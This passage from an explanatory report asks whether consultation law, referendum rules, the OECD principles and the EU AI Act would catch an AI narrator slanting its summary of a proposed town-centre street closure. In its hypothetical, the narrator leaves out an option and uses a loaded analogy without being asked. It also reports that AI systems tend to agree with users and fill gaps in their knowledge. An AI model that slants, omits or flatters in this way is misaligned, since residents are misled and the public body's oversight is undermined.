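But the duty doesn't always apply. Lord Reed based it on the purpose of the particular statute, and pointed to an earlier consultation on closing a court building where people hadn't needed a list of alternatives. The duty may or may not apply to a street closure, because residents of Tarnbridge can probably think of a Saturday-only closure themselves but can't know why the council decided against it.

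### When the short version leaves too much out

Suppose the council's full paper records that officers considered closing the streets only on Saturdays and rejected the idea. An AI narrator condenses the paper to 150 words, leaves out the Saturday option, and writes that heavy traffic "means" the centre has to close to cars. Anyone could still find that option in the full paper on the same website.

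That might not make the consultation lawful, judging by the High Court's *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025). The case concerned a 2023 government consultation on the test that decides whether disabled people have to look for work. The department published a full paper and an Easy Read version, a simplified text for people who find ordinary documents difficult. Many claimants stood to lose £390.06 a month, which an expert could work out from an annex to the full paper. The Easy Read version didn't mention the loss and told readers that the government would not "take away money" from people who didn't work or get ready for work.

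Mr Justice Calver found both documents misleading. He was especially critical of the Easy Read version, because the most vulnerable people were likely to rely on it and unfairness to one group of consultees is enough to make a consultation unlawful. The government also lost because it had allowed less than eight weeks and hadn't said that saving money was one of its main aims. But the judge said he would have ruled the consultation unlawful solely because it failed to explain the proposals.

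An AI summary serves much the same purpose as an Easy Read document, so a court might well ask what someone who read only the summary would believe. The council would probably have to answer for the text as if its own staff had written it, because the duty to consult fairly falls on the public body. A chatbot is harder to judge. If it mentions the Saturday option in 95 answers out of 100, a court would have to decide whether the other five made the whole consultation unfair, and the claimant would need the logs to prove that those five existed. Neither case involved AI, so this is an extrapolation. The duty doesn't cover accounts that the council has no part in, such as a search engine's summary or a resident's podcast.

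### How much slant the courts allow

These cases show that an omission can be enough to make an explanation unfair. The High Court quoted a test under which an explanation "is not unfair unless something material has been omitted" or materially misstated. An AI summary that gives the 210 lost parking spaces but leaves out the 160 new ones could fail that test. A summary that gives both figures would probably pass, even if it opened with the artery analogy or put the drawbacks last.

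Claimants also have to persuade the court that the consultation was so unfair as to be unlawful, which usually means that something went "clearly and radically wrong". Local Government Lawyer describes a later case in which a claimant argued that an online form had "shepherded" people into commenting on how to carry out a council's proposals, not whether to adopt them. This resembles the complaint about Haringey's questionnaire. The court agreed that parts of the consultation could have been better but emphasised that the threshold for unlawfulness is high.

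Winning a legal challenge may not change much either. The Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful, but by then the new scheme had been running for more than 18 months, and the court decided that ordering a new consultation would be disproportionate.

English councils must also have regard to a 2011 government code on publicity, under which material about a council's own policies should be as objective as possible. A loaded analogy arguably isn't objective, so the code goes further than the court cases in that respect. But its firmest rule is against campaigns whose primary purpose is to persuade, and no one intended to persuade if the AI system added the analogy without being asked.

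### When people vote

The rules on wording are stricter for referendums. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the UK's Electoral Commission to consider whether a proposed question is intelligible and to publish any views it has. Under its own guidelines, the Commission also checks that the wording doesn't mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer.

In 2015 the government proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The commission found that people thought this question favoured staying, although it contained no false statement. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union", and Parliament accepted this. Like Haringey's booklet, the original wording named one option and left people to infer the other.

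The commission has wording tested on members of the public. For the Scottish independence referendum, Ipsos interviewed 203 people and ran ten focus groups with another 62. This method works well for finding questions that confuse people or sound loaded, but poorly for finding small framing effects, which people rarely notice in themselves. Even if Ipsos had split all 265 people between two wordings and compared their answers, it could have reliably detected only differences of about d = 0.34 or larger.

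The Electoral Commission also assesses only what is on the ballot paper. It defines "referendum question" as the preamble, the question and the answers, which leaves out most of what voters read before they decide.

Swiss law does regulate the explanation. Before a national vote, every voter gets a booklet from the federal government. The Federal Act on Political Rights requires the government's explanation to be short and objective and to take account of the views of significant minorities. When a committee has forced the vote by collecting signatures, it supplies its own arguments for the booklet. If Tarnbridge adopted the same rule, Ruth Amory and other opponents of the closure could write part of what the AI narrator tells people.

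The best-known Swiss breach of the rules on official information involved an incorrect figure. In 2016 voters rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples by 50.8% to 49.2%. The government had told them that about 80,000 two-income couples were paying more tax because they were married, when the real number was about 454,000. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a national vote.

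### The OECD's principles

Organisers of mini-publics often have no statute to follow, so voluntary standards matter more to them. Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, sets out 11 principles that the OECD developed with practitioners. (The OECD held its own public consultation on them in 2020, which lasted three weeks.)

Under the principles, participants should have "a wide range of accurate, relevant, and accessible evidence", question the speakers, and choose some of the experts and advocates themselves. The word "balanced" doesn't appear, and neutral wording is required only in the question that the organisers set. An AI summary could therefore draw on a wide range of accurate evidence, open with the artery analogy, and still meet the standard.

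The principle about who runs the process might do more to prevent a slant. Under it, a team at arm's length from the public body should have the final say on how the process works and, depending on the context, a board with members of different viewpoints should oversee it. In Tarnbridge, somebody other than the council, which wants the closure, would write the narrator's instructions. But the principles are voluntary and aren't meant for a six-week online survey. They call for at least four full days of meetings unless organisers can justify less.

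### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act of 2024. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that it covers companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It could therefore apply to an American company's chatbot in an Irish town, but normally not to one used only in England. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the timetable. These are the dates for the provisions that matter most here:

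| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence elections | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the new dates. The transparency duties kept their August start date, according to Cobalt, another law firm. The amending law added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), but these concern sexual imagery and don't affect briefings.

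The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also be one they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

An unprompted slant would have trouble meeting nearly all of these conditions. Participants in the crime experiments could all see the metaphor on the page, which counts against calling it subliminal, even though hardly any of them noticed its influence. The word "purposefully" is an obstacle if nobody chose the slant, although the distortion can be an effect rather than the aim. A shift of 0.11 standard deviations, the average for political metaphors, hardly looks like an appreciable impairment. Ruth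 Amory might lose her shop, which could well be a significant harm, but somebody would have to show that the slant changed residents' answers and that those answers changed the council's decision.

**Elections and referendums.** The high-risk category includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote in one, according to the text on SpringLex. A consultation without a vote is neither, so the Tarnbridge narrator would fall outside the category. The European Commission's examples leave a little doubt, because they include a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support "a candidate or policy". But the Commission's stated reason is the effect on the electorate's choice, and none of its examples is a consultation without a vote.

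If the closure went to a local referendum, whether the system counted as high-risk would depend on its intended purpose. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes a passage from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) saying that a system must be directed towards electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". Under that wording, a council chatbot designed to win votes for the closure would be high-risk. One designed to be neutral probably wouldn't be, even if it used the artery analogy in 70 answers out of 100 and moved the vote. The wording could still change before the Commission adopts the final guidelines, which it planned to do by the end of 2026.

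The transparency duties are the ones most likely to apply to an AI narrator. The supplier of a chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A council that publishes AI-written text to inform people about a matter of public interest has to disclose that AI wrote it. It is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Labels on text do little to reduce persuasion, so the exemption may be more useful than the duty. It gives the council a reason to have someone read the text before publishing it, although the reviewer doesn't have to look for a slant.

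### Guidance on AI in consultations

Much of the British government's recent work on AI in consultations concerns what happens after people respond. *Consult* (2026), a tool that helps officials analyse responses, has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked 144 members of the public about the tool. Most were comfortable with it because it does a small part of the work, has human oversight and doesn't make decisions. They might feel differently about an AI narrator, which could write the only account of a plan that residents see, without anyone checking it first.

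The UK government's AI Playbook gives public bodies general advice on using AI, including on quality assurance, user research and managing risk. The Consultation Institute trains people who run consultations, and its trainers find that many staff don't know that AI systems tend to agree with the user and fill gaps in their knowledge. The institute warns that misinformation could therefore end up in a briefing document or a consultation summary.

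### A slant that breaks no rule

Suppose the Tarnbridge narrator follows all of these rules. Its figures are right, it mentions the Saturday option and the 160 new spaces, it carries a label, and nobody told it to favour the closure, but it still compares the centre to a blocked artery in 70 of 100 answers. An English court would be unlikely to find a material omission or misstatement. Under the EU's act, the label would satisfy the transparency duties, and the system wouldn't be high-risk because there is no vote and no intention to influence one. The Swiss requirement of objectivity comes closer to covering the analogy, but it applies to votes.

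Even a slant that breaks the rules can go unchallenged, because somebody has to notice it and complain. In the case about disability benefits, the government's lawyer argued that none of the responses showed any misunderstanding. Mr Justice Calver answered that people who wrongly believed the proposals would help them might see no need to respond, so nobody would find out that the document had misled them.
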